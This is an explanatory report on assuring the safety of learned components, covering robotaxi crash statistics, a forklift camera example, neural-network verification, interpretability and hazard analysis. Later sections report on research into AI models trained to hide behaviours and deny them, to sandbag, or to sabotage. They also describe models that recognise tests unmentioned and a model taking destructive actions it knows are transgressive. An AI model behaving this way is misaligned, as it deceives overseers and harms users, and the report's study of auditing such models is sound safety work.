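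Waymo (2026) argued in June that its results had held up as its service expanded to airports and a wider area around San Francisco. In Atlanta, its cars had 86 per cent fewer injury crashes over 5.4 million miles. This is good evidence that performance can carry over to a new city, at least one with mild winters.

The evidence on serious injuries builds up more slowly. By the end of June, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without a serious-injury crash. Human drivers would be expected to have about two over that distance, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as those drivers would still have about a 15 per cent chance of having none.

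### Failures that nobody counts

The rule also assumes that somebody notices every failure. Crashes are easier to count than most failures, but even Waymo's comparison leaves some out. It includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, to match how police records count human-driven vehicles. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason and two cars behind it collide with each other, Waymo's crash rate doesn't include that crash.

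*Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026), a podcast episode, raises this objection and several others. One is that many robotaxis travel empty, so fewer people are there to get hurt. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in their sample had no occupants. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much as injury crashes. This seems to answer most of the objection.

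Koopman also points to the staff who help robotaxis remotely. Waymo's cars can ask a person for advice in unusual situations, so the crash rate measures the performance of the cars and those people together. If Waymo had fewer staff per car, the earlier rate would no longer describe the whole system.

Outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for other companies, because US law requires them to report crashes but not mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage and covers every company that files reports. This method can show that intersection crashes make up a relatively small share of a company's crashes, but not whether the company has few crashes overall.

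The forklift's failures are even easier to miss. Suppose its camera fails to detect someone, but the person steps aside in time. Nobody is hurt or files a report, so the hour is recorded as failure-free.

### Disputed baselines

Even with every crash counted, the result depends on the human drivers chosen for comparison. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27.

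Much of the gap comes from choices that both sides explain. Waymo assumes that people fail to report 32 per cent of injury crashes and raises the human rate to compensate. It also weights the rate towards the busy streets where its cars drive. Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area. Instead of raising the human rate, they deal with underreporting by removing minor crashes from Waymo's count.

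In a rough comparison using the figures least favourable to Waymo, its own overall injury rate of 0.67 per million miles is 55 per cent below the uncorrected human rate of 1.49 in the IIHS study. The real reduction is probably larger, because Waymo's count includes injuries that a human driver might not have reported.

People also disagree about which human drivers a robotaxi should have to beat. The average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues consider the average a legitimate baseline, but they warn that beating it doesn't make a robotaxi "safe". A robotaxi could be safer than the average driver and still more dangerous than a sober, attentive one. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so researchers can't easily calculate their crash rate.

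An average can also hide a change in who gets hurt. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* treats lower net harm as only a starting point, and describes a hypothetical robotaxi that hits a child on a sled because its training never covered one. More data can settle some of these worries. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate with cyclists was 19 per cent above the human rate, but that was based on three crashes. Waymo's later figures, over a much greater distance, show 9 crashes that injured cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65.

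### One fault across a whole fleet

The 3/n rule treats failures as independent. That is a reasonable approximation for human drivers, since one driver's mistake rarely causes another driver to make it. But cars with the same weights fail in the same situations, so if they all misread an unusual road marking, thousands of uneventful hours on roads without that marking won't reveal the problem.

A single severe event can also matter more than the average. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her along the road. Cruise stopped driverless service that month. No one could have learned from a crash rate, however low, that the car might keep moving with a person underneath it.

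### Staged tests and simulation

Engineers can shorten testing by staging dangerous situations. Suppose someone steps out in front of a forklift once in every 1,000 operating hours. To keep misses below one per million hours, the camera must miss fewer than one in 1,000 of these people. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 staged encounters without a miss would show this with 95 per cent confidence. It would take 3 million hours of ordinary driving to produce that many encounters.

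For several situations, engineers add up the products:

failure rate = Σ (how often each situation occurs × chance of failure in that situation)

The saving is large, but the engineers must know how often each situation occurs, and the sum leaves out any situation they failed to foresee. The 3,000 encounters must also vary as much as real ones do, because pushing the same dummy out from the same rack 3,000 times would mostly test one encounter.

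Simulation makes it easy to vary test conditions. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its own software in the drivers' place. The software avoided every crash when it took the role of the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent of crashes when it took the role of the other driver. This is useful evidence about the crashes people cause, but it can't reveal crashes that only a robotaxi would cause, because the reconstructions include only crashes between human drivers.

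*TeraSim* (2025) goes further and tries to estimate a crash rate by simulating ordinary traffic. In about 6,000 runs, the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system, crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. For a system this bad, the simulator's accuracy hardly matters, since even if the estimate were ten times too high, the software would still crash roughly 200 times as often as a human.

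The simulator gave the planning software the exact position of every object and the state of every traffic light. This is common because realistic camera images are harder to simulate than moving cars, but it bypasses perception, a major use of learned components. A perfect score in such a test would not show whether the system could detect a pedestrian with its cameras.

Simulator validity becomes a bigger problem as the target failure rate falls. Engineers can test whether a simulator reproduces known crash rates for human drivers, but they have almost no real observations to compare with its one-in-a-billion events.

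### Near misses

Another way to save time is to count near misses, which happen far more often than accidents. Researchers often measure them by time to collision, the distance to an obstacle divided by the closing speed. A forklift 1 metre from someone and approaching at 2 metres per second has a time to collision of half a second, and the manufacturer could log every such moment.

The forklift's laser scanner also helps identify near misses. Each time it stops the truck for a person when the camera should already have slowed the truck, the camera has probably failed. Those stops could reveal a poor camera within weeks, before anyone is hurt.

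To estimate serious harm from near misses, engineers need to know the ratio between them, and Waymo's data suggest that a learned system may not share the human ratio. Human drivers on the streets where Waymo operates have about 18 injury crashes for each serious one. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about 10 serious ones, but there were 3. The human ratio overestimated serious crashes here, but it could underestimate them for a system that rarely has small accidents and occasionally fails to notice someone while driving at full speed.

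### Adding earlier evidence

Bayesian methods combine test results with what people already had reason to believe. Littlewood and Strigini worked out how little a clean record means without any such prior evidence. If every failure rate seems equally plausible at first, then after n hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another m hours is:

n/(n + m)

So a clean year gives only an even chance that the next year will be clean too.

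Good prior evidence improves on this. Suppose the forklift's development records make an assessor 90 per cent sure that the camera fails once in 10 million hours, with a 10 per cent chance that something went badly wrong and it fails once in 10,000 hours. A good camera is 20 times as likely as a bad one to run for 30,000 hours without failing, so if the camera passes that test, the assessor's probability that it is bad falls from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent.

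The remaining doubt depends heavily on the failure rate assumed for a bad camera. If a bad camera would fail once in 100,000 hours, it would probably also pass a 30,000-hour test, so the same clean record would reduce the doubt only to about 8 per cent. The assessor cannot tell from the test which assumption is right. For very low failure rates, most of the confidence has to come from the prior evidence, which brings back the questions about development records that measurement was supposed to avoid.

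Insurers handle a similar problem with credibility weighting. They blend a customer's own claims record with that of a broader group, and give the customer's record more weight as it grows. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies this idea to robotaxis whose operating conditions change, where older miles may no longer deserve full weight.

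### Release in stages

Since most of the evidence comes from real use, a developer can start with a few machines and add more as the record grows. This limits how many people are exposed to a fault nobody has found yet.

A failure-free record offers less assurance when a fleet grows quickly. Suppose a small fleet has run for n hours without a failure, and its owner then runs a fleet ten times larger for the same length of time. Without prior evidence, the formula gives the larger fleet only a one-in-11 chance of avoiding a failure. Koopman's *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning* describes the same pattern from experience. Each tenfold increase in fleet size turns a new set of quirks into real problems, and by about 100 cars these include wet concrete and utility poles in the middle of the street.

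Staged release also depends on someone watching the figures closely enough to stop the expansion if necessary. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says US data collection "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously. Teoh and colleagues had to read hundreds of crash descriptions by hand, and their results came out 18 months after the last crash they studied. They recommend that regulators require every company to report its mileage by month, location and type of operation.

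Waymo tests each candidate software version against its own acceptance criteria and makes a safety case before release. It accumulates the miles behind its crash record only after release, so it uses that record to check whether the approval process worked rather than to approve new software.

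## The case for examining the trained model itself

Other researchers would rather look inside a trained model before anyone uses it. Its weights completely describe what it computes. Anyone who has them can calculate the output for any input, including inputs that no test team has thought of, and could in principle work out what the model does across all inputs, neither of which is possible with a human driver.

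Formal verification treats the network as a formula and proves statements about it. The answers are mathematically certain, but the questions must be stated precisely. Interpretability research looks for the internal features and computations that produce a model's outputs and describes them in terms people understand. It can address much vaguer questions, such as why a camera missed someone, but its answers are far less certain.

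### Proving what a network can output

A verification tool needs a property of the form "for every input in region X, the output lies in set Y". In an input-output property, X describes a situation, such as every gap shorter than one metre, and Y might be all speeds below half a metre per second. A robustness property starts from a single input x and requires the network to give the same answer for every input x′ near it:

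if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for every i, then label(x′) = label(x)

For an image, i runs over the pixels, and δ is the most that any pixel may change.

Testing cannot prove either kind of property, because even a small region contains too many inputs to try. Bound propagation covers all of them at once. It starts with the range of each input variable and works out, layer by layer, the range of values that each node could produce.

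Here is a network with one input, x, between 0 and 1, and two hidden nodes:

y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As x goes from 0 to 1, 2x − 1 goes from −1 to 1, so the first node produces values between 0 and 1. The second node also produces values between 0 and 1, so adding the ranges puts y between 0 and 2.

That is correct but loose. For y to equal 2, both nodes would have to produce 1 at once, but the first does so only at x = 1 and the second only at x = 0. Plain interval arithmetic does not account for both nodes sharing the same x.

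Case splitting recovers some of this information. The tool cuts the input range at x = 0.5 and treats each half separately:

- For x from 0 to 0.5, the first node produces 0 and the second between 0.5 and 1, so y is between 0.5 and 1.
- For x from 0.5 to 1, the first node produces between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so y is between 0 and 1.5.

This proves that y never exceeds 1.5. Another cut at 0.75 lowers the limit to 1.25, and one more at 0.875 lowers it to 1.125.

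The true range is 0.5 to 1, and a tool can find it by keeping formulas instead of ranges. In the left half the first node is off, so y = 1 − x. In the right half both nodes are on, so y = (2x − 1) + (1 − x) = x. In each half y is a straight line, so its highest and lowest values are at the ends.

Each node that could be either on or off may double the number of cases, so 300 such nodes could require 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In practice, many nodes need no split. The second node above needs none because 1 − x is never negative when x is between 0 and 1.

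### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known early success is *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which examined prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The system's developers had trained 45 small networks to replace a large lookup table. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes and takes five numbers that describe the speeds and relative positions of two aircraft. It scores five possible advisories ("clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to either side), and the system picks the one with the lowest score.

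Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and checked 171 combinations of property and network. Their tool proved 130, found counterexamples to 36 and ran out of time on 5. It proved, for instance, that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. The proofs were slow, and one property took about 110 hours across 41 networks. But the tool often had to split only about a tenth of the nodes before tighter bounds settled the rest.

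Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 were for one property, which said that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. On reflection, the networks' behaviour was acceptable and the property was wrong, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even if that was to turn. The other counterexample confirmed a real disagreement with the lookup table that simulations had also revealed and retraining was meant to fix.

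The proofs cover only the advice given to the aircraft. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that following this advice prevents collisions.

### The 2026 verification competition

Verification tools have improved greatly since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) compares 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track of the latest annual contest. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with case splitting on a graphics processor. It solved 94 per cent of the problems, producing 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Each ACAS Xu problem had a time limit of 116 seconds. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved almost as many problems, and its two developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

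The networks varied enormously in size.

| Network | Weights and other parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor | 275 | The controller keeps the aircraft stable within a region |
| Filter for questions to a medical chatbot | 4,000 | All inputs in a region around a sentence and its rewordings get the same label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice suits the situation |
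| Estimator of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000–262,000 | The estimate stays in range and moves in the right direction |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives a change of 1/255 in every pixel |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | The label survives small pixel changes |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values |

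The largest entry, VGG-16, is less impressive than it looks because only 18 problems concern it. The transformers have two or three layers and classify about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. A simplified object detector works on images 52 pixels square. Another set of problems tests whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves, but the movement can be as little as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a forklift travelling at 2 metres per second covers in five millionths of a second.

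The people who propose problems choose ones that suit the tools and the time limits, so the 94 per cent is also not a success rate for networks in general.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this tends to make them less accurate. One network in the competition, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 in every pixel, labels only 57 per cent of its test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove that the label is correct and robust for 35 per cent of the test images.

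Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. The organisers would eventually like every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but a truck's chip rounds every result, so a property proved by a narrow margin could fail on the chip.

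Even so, these methods suit some aviation components well. Collins Aerospace contributed the network for aircraft parts to bring verification researchers and the aerospace industry closer together. In 2023 it published a report with EASA on formal methods for learning assurance. The FAA wants applicants to specify how sensitive a model is to small changes in its input, and bound propagation can help show this.

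Verification could also help with retraining. The competition's new file format allows a property to refer to several networks, so engineers can ask whether a retrained network ever differs from its predecessor by more than a set amount. For a network the size of ACAS Xu, that could replace a lot of repeated testing. This is harder than checking one network because the tool has to analyze both sets of nodes at once.

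### Why nobody can write "detects every person"

The ACAS Xu properties were possible to write because the network's inputs are distances, angles and speeds. A forklift's camera system receives pixels, so to prove that it detects every person, engineers would have to define X as the set of all images that contain a person.

There are 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible grey images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, a number with about 24,000 digits. To specify a person detector, engineers would need a formula that separates the images showing a person from all the others. Such a formula would itself be a perfect person detector, and the manufacturer could install it instead of the network. The Bureau of Indian Standards text lists "non-existence of an a priori specification" first among the problems of verifying AI systems.

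Robustness proofs avoid this by starting from images that people have already labelled. If the team proves robustness for 1,000 images, it has covered only the tiny region around each one. When a person takes one step to the left, many pixels change by far more than 1/255, so the new image is outside the old region. A network can also be robustly wrong, for example by failing to detect a crouching person however the pixels vary within the limit.

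Some researchers replace pixels with a few meaningful numbers. In one set of competition problems, a second network generates a picture of a vehicle ahead from its distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. The tool can then check whether the distance read from the picture is close to the input distance. A similar method connects an image generator to a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. These proofs cover every picture the generator can produce within the stated limits. But the generator is also a trained network, and nobody has shown that it can produce everything a real camera will capture.

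The forklift's designers could use one network to estimate the distance to the nearest person and a second, much smaller one to choose the speed. Engineers could then prove that the second network never outputs a speed above 1 metre per second when the estimate is below 3.9 metres, but they would not have proved that the estimate is right.

### How interpretability methods work

Interpretability work can start without a written property. Its oldest common tool for images is the saliency map, which colours each pixel by how strongly a small change in it would affect the output. For a person detector with output p, the simplest version colours each pixel i by the size of ∂p/∂xᵢ. If the map is brightest on the stripes of high-visibility vests, the network may be relying on the vests, and the team can test it on people without them. But the map shows only where the output is sensitive, not what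 the network computes from those pixels. Some maps don't show even that. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones and found that the maps from some popular methods barely changed.

A probe tests whether a layer contains a particular piece of information. The values a layer produces for one input are its activations, h. Engineers collect activations from labelled examples and train a simple classifier on them, usually:

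p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Only the probe's parameters, w and b, are trained, and the network stays unchanged. If the probe works on new examples, the information is there in an easily readable form. For example, if a probe on a middle layer detects crouching people whom the camera system's final output misses, the fault is probably in the later layers. A working probe doesn't prove that the network uses the information, and engineers can build one only for something they have already thought to label.

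Feature dictionaries are meant to reveal things nobody thought to label. A single node often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for combinations of nodes that each stand for one. The usual method is the sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each activation h from a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the coefficients z, so only a few are non-zero for any one input. For Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, a typical dictionary has 73,728 directions for a layer with 2,304 values. People or another AI model then look at the inputs that activate each direction most and name the direction. A name like "person" is a hypothesis about what the direction represents, and researchers can test it by changing the coefficient and watching the output.

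Circuit tracing connects features in different layers to explain how the network reached a particular output. Researchers draw a graph of which features influenced which, then suppress some of them to check whether the output changes as they would expect from the graph. A successful trace gives causal evidence about that one input. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that their version gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

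A newer method explains a model's activations in plain English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Leaving out important information makes rebuilding harder, so training favours informative descriptions, but it does not directly reward them for being true.

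### Searching for planted flaws

Since nobody knows every fault in a real model, researchers test these methods by planting a flaw and asking investigators to find it. Most such tests use language models, so their results may not carry over to vision systems or flight controllers.

In an early auditing game, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) later built a much larger test, *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta language model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess to it. One version gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and another writes programs that cheat on tests.

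The investigator was an AI agent that could chat with the model and use one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's side of the conversation | 53.2% |
| Investigator writes the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
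| Summaries from a separate automated audit | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't examine the model's internals. They did well only when a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for them; otherwise, they were no better than ordinary chat.

Interpretability tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confession. On models with stronger training against confession, they made the investigator slightly worse. In the hardest group, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2 per cent.

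One model was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model, but in 8 of 16 with a feature dictionary, which pointed it towards AI policy, and in 15 of 16 with prompting tools. For the model that cheated on programming tests, the dictionary showed features about competitive programming, but the agent usually failed to work out what they meant. Sheshadri and colleagues used a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the agent, and a better one might have got more from the same evidence.

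Looking inside the model was more useful in a game about models that deliberately do badly on tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes how one team trained five models, some to underperform and some as decoys, and another team tried to tell them apart. Reading transcripts and asking the models to admit to underperforming mostly failed, because the underperforming models closely imitated weaker ones. Probes did better at first. The first team then added distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives, which set off false alarms until the other team lost confidence in its probes. Training an underperforming model on a single correct example restored its full performance in every case, but the same training also improved honest models, so it could not reliably identify the dishonest ones.

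Investigators may not need interpretability to find obvious flaws. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work without hiding it, then mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations. A human reviewing the results correctly identified all five models within two hours. The auditor's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these got lost among the other transcripts.

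### Feature dictionaries and simpler methods

Around 2024, feature dictionaries seemed the most promising way to fully explain what happens inside a model. Several groups have since compared them with simpler methods, with mostly disappointing results.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests to a language model, including requests disguised in ways absent from the training examples. An ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the new disguises. A probe limited to one dictionary feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could fit them, but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new disguises. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team deprioritized basic research on dictionaries in 2025.

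*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested probes built on sparse autoencoders under difficult conditions, including scarce data and wrong labels, and found no consistent advantage over simple baselines.

The dictionaries may contain the right features, and probing may just be a poor use for them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four dictionary designs on them. Each design accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. The recovered features were almost all among the most common. This is bad for safety work, where rare situations matter most.

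Korznikov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on real language models while keeping some parts of each dictionary at or near random values. These dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, while normal dictionaries scored 0.90 and 0.72. So a high score on the usual tests is little evidence that a dictionary has found the features a model uses.

Dictionaries can still help teams check their training data. Smith and colleagues found that theirs quickly exposed flaws, such as formatting differences that revealed which requests were harmful. A forklift team could use one to discover, for example, that every image with a person in it came from the same warehouse. However, Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results on such problems with simpler methods.

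Other researchers have gone back to studying single nodes, or neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours, although they usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers do. They also tested methods that developers had used to make models forget hazardous knowledge, and most seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A behavioural test could easily miss this, because a model that conceals a fact may give the same answers as one that lacks it.

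### Interpretability at AI companies

AI companies already use some of these methods before release. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their plain-English descriptions to look for signs that the model had recognised a test without mentioning it. They found such signs and confirmed them with other methods. Unmentioned recognition is a serious problem for anyone who judges models by measured performance, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in service.

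A later assessment of Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. According to Anthropic, interpretability analyses indicate that it "is aware that these actions are transgressive" at the time. If so, teaching the model which actions are forbidden would not be enough to fix the problem.

The methods also help after something has gone wrong. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that over the past year Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully understanding how networks work to safety problems that need answers within about 18 months. These include investigating real incidents, such as cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and computers. Investigators want to know what influenced the model's decision, but its written reasoning may not show this. Lindsey notes that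 newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes internal evidence more important. The same concern has led the team to work on monitors that read a model's activations as it runs.

The evidence supports using interpretability to find faults, although well-designed prompting often finds more. The evidence also supports using interpretability to explain incidents. An investigator knows which output to explain, can change a suspected feature to see whether the output changes, and can check the explanation by other means. Even a partial explanation may suggest a repair.

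### Showing that a fault is absent

A safety case for the forklift must go further and give evidence that the camera has no dangerous fault. When a search finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the method is. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden fault. If the search would find such a fault 58 per cent of the time, like the best tool in AuditBench, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5 per cent. At the 22 per cent success rate for the hardest models, the chance falls only to about 8 per cent. Repeating the search doesn't help much if the method can't detect that type of fault.

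Even these figures may be generous. The AuditBench agent was told that every model had a flaw and was given ten guesses. The researchers also planted each flaw through brief extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually during the original training.

Formal proof can show that a network lacks a particular fault, if engineers can specify the fault and the network is small enough. It therefore suits a controller with a few physical inputs much better than a network that processes camera images.

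Some researchers expect interpretability to provide this kind of assurance too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a 2025 essay that it should work like a medical scan that detects a wide range of problems before a patient has symptoms. His target was for it to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Supporters can point out that every computation in a network can be measured, unlike those in a brain, and that the tools are improving quickly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents given their descriptions beat other methods at finding a planted flaw, and could succeed even without access to the training data.

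Smith and colleagues are more doubtful, at least about dictionaries. They question whether a network contains a definite set of "true concepts" to discover. They also argue that if dictionaries were a big step forward, it should be easier to find tasks where they beat simple methods. Their dictionaries also lost information. Probes did worse on the rebuilt activations than on the originals, so an auditor who reads only the dictionary might miss the part that matters. They still think interpretability could be useful, since an imperfect account of a model may be good enough to catch it deceiving people.

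Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the company's models, and its argument does not depend on a scan. Of the four supporting claims, one draws on assessment of the models themselves. The other three draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and the training these models received. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

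## Can the hazards be listed in advance?

Every kind of safety argument for a learned component starts from a list of what could go wrong. An engineer who keeps the forklift's camera outside the safety function has to know which states the scanner and brakes must prevent. The data team has to know which people to photograph, the testers have to know which encounters to stage, and an auditor of the weights has to know which faults to look for. All of them will probably miss a hazard that isn't on the list. Service records can still reveal it, but only after the truck has started driving among people.

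Engineers have several methods for listing hazards, most of them older than machine learning. Some start from what the whole machine does to its surroundings, so they work the same way whatever is inside it. Others start from how the parts break, and these are hard to apply to a trained network.

### Hazard analysis and risk assessment

Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) examines what a machine does without looking at how it works inside. Engineers list the forklift's actions (drive, turn, lift, stop), ask how each could hurt someone, and rate the results. For cars, *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives the three ratings as severity (how badly people could be hurt), exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether someone can still avoid the harm). Machinery engineers use close equivalents. A forklift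 can seriously injure someone, and people are often in the aisles, but they can usually step aside. In the usual scheme for machinery, this gives performance level d.

None of these ratings depends on whether code or weights set the truck's speed, so HARA carries over almost intact. The exception is the definition of a hazard, which the car standard, ISO 26262, limits to harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. Salay and colleagues recommend widening it to include harm from the way people and vehicles interact. In their example, a driver may come to trust automated steering so much that they stop watching the road, which puts them in danger even though the steering hasn't malfunctioned.

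The narrow definition also affects later ratings. Under ISO 26262, a part rated QM needs only ordinary quality management. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework* gives the example of a perception module rated QM that fails to identify objects on the road under certain conditions, without any hardware fault.

### Failure modes and fault trees

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the parts. For each part, engineers write down how it can fail, what would happen to the machine, and how often to expect it. Part of a sheet for the forklift might look like this:

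| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Source for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake relay | Contacts stick together | Brakes don't engage | Manufacturer's life tests |
| Camera cable | Breaks | No image, so the truck slows down | Records of past repairs |
| Person-detection network | Doesn't report a visible person | Truck stays at full speed | Depends on the person, the light and the background |

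An engineer can easily add the network to the sheet, but its row is less useful than the others. A relay can fail in only a few ways, and each has a physical cause that an engineer can look up. The network's failure mode, "Doesn't report a visible person", covers every crouching, half-hidden or oddly dressed person the network might miss, and an engineer can't use the sheet to find out which ones those are.

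A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from one unwanted event back to the combinations of failures, joined by AND and OR, that could cause it. Suppose the event is that the truck fails to stop in time for a person. The camera misses 5 people in 1,000, as in the earlier test, and the scanner and brakes fail once in 10,000 times they are needed.

When the person is far ahead in an open aisle, either system can prevent the collision, so it happens only if both fail. If they fail independently, the probability is 0.005 × 0.0001, or one in 2 million encounters. When the person steps out from between the racks, the scanner can prevent the collision only if the camera has already slowed the truck. Either failure is then enough to cause a collision, and the probability is about 0.005 + 0.0001, or one in 200.

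The tree is worth drawing even when it includes a learned component, because it shows that the same equipment gives 10,000 times less protection near the racks. But nobody can draw that branch without first thinking of a person between the racks. The numbers are also less trustworthy than they look, because the camera's miss rate depends on conditions. If it misses 20 per cent of people who crouch in dim light, the open-aisle figure for them is one in 50,000. A relay's failure rate also varies with temperature and load, but engineers know which conditions matter for a relay.

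### One pass of STPA

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) argues that FMEA and fault trees share a deeper problem. They look for failures, but parts can meet their requirements and still cause an accident together. The Mars Polar Lander's software used sensors in the legs to detect landing. Engineers expected the legs to produce false signals as they unfolded, but nobody had put this into the software requirements. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

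System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe control. The method treats a system as a set of loops in which a controller sends commands, receives feedback and keeps a process model, its current description of what it controls. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), which compares STPA with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) for machine-learning systems, notes that STPA does not focus on reliability, failures or the likelihood of risks. STPA therefore doesn't need a failure rate for the network.

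For the forklift, the analysis begins with the loss to be prevented, which is injury to a person. The hazard is that the truck is moving too fast to stop before it reaches someone. Inverting the hazard gives the safety constraint that the truck must always be able to stop in time. The engineers then draw the control structure. The camera system sends speed limits to the drive, the scanner can trigger a stop, and images and wheel speeds provide feedback. Warehouse managers belong in the drawing too, since they decide where people may walk.

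Then the engineers take each command in turn. For the command "slow to 1 metre per second", the four types of unsafe control listed in slides by Thomas (2013) become:

1. The command is missing when safety requires it. Someone is standing between the racks, and the truck continues at 2 metres per second.
2. The command itself creates danger. The truck slows sharply with a tall load, which topples onto someone.
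3. The command comes at the wrong time. By the earlier calculation, the truck needs 2.9 metres to react, slow down and still have room to stop, and the command comes when the person is 2 metres away.
4. The command ends too soon or lasts too long. The truck speeds up before it has passed the person, or it crawls through empty aisles until the staff switch the camera system off.

The last step is to work out how each of these could happen. For example, the truck could speed up too soon if someone near the racks bends down behind a pallet. The network correctly reports that no person is visible, so the process model changes from "person ahead" to "aisle empty", and the speed rule, written in ordinary code, lifts the limit. The person then stands up and steps out 1.5 metres in front of the truck, which needs 2.6 metres to stop.

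Every part worked as intended, so an FMEA sheet has no obvious row for this accident. The scenario leads directly to a new constraint: after detecting a person, the truck must stay slow until it has passed that spot or has a clear view of the empty space. Programmers can add this to the speed rule without retraining anything.

STPA is less helpful with the first type of unsafe control. An engineer can use it to identify the possibility that the network won't report a person in plain view, but not to identify which people the network will miss. The steps up to the list of unsafe commands carry over to learned components because they don't require looking inside them, but the search for causes carries over only until it reaches the weights.

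### ISO 21448 and harm without malfunction

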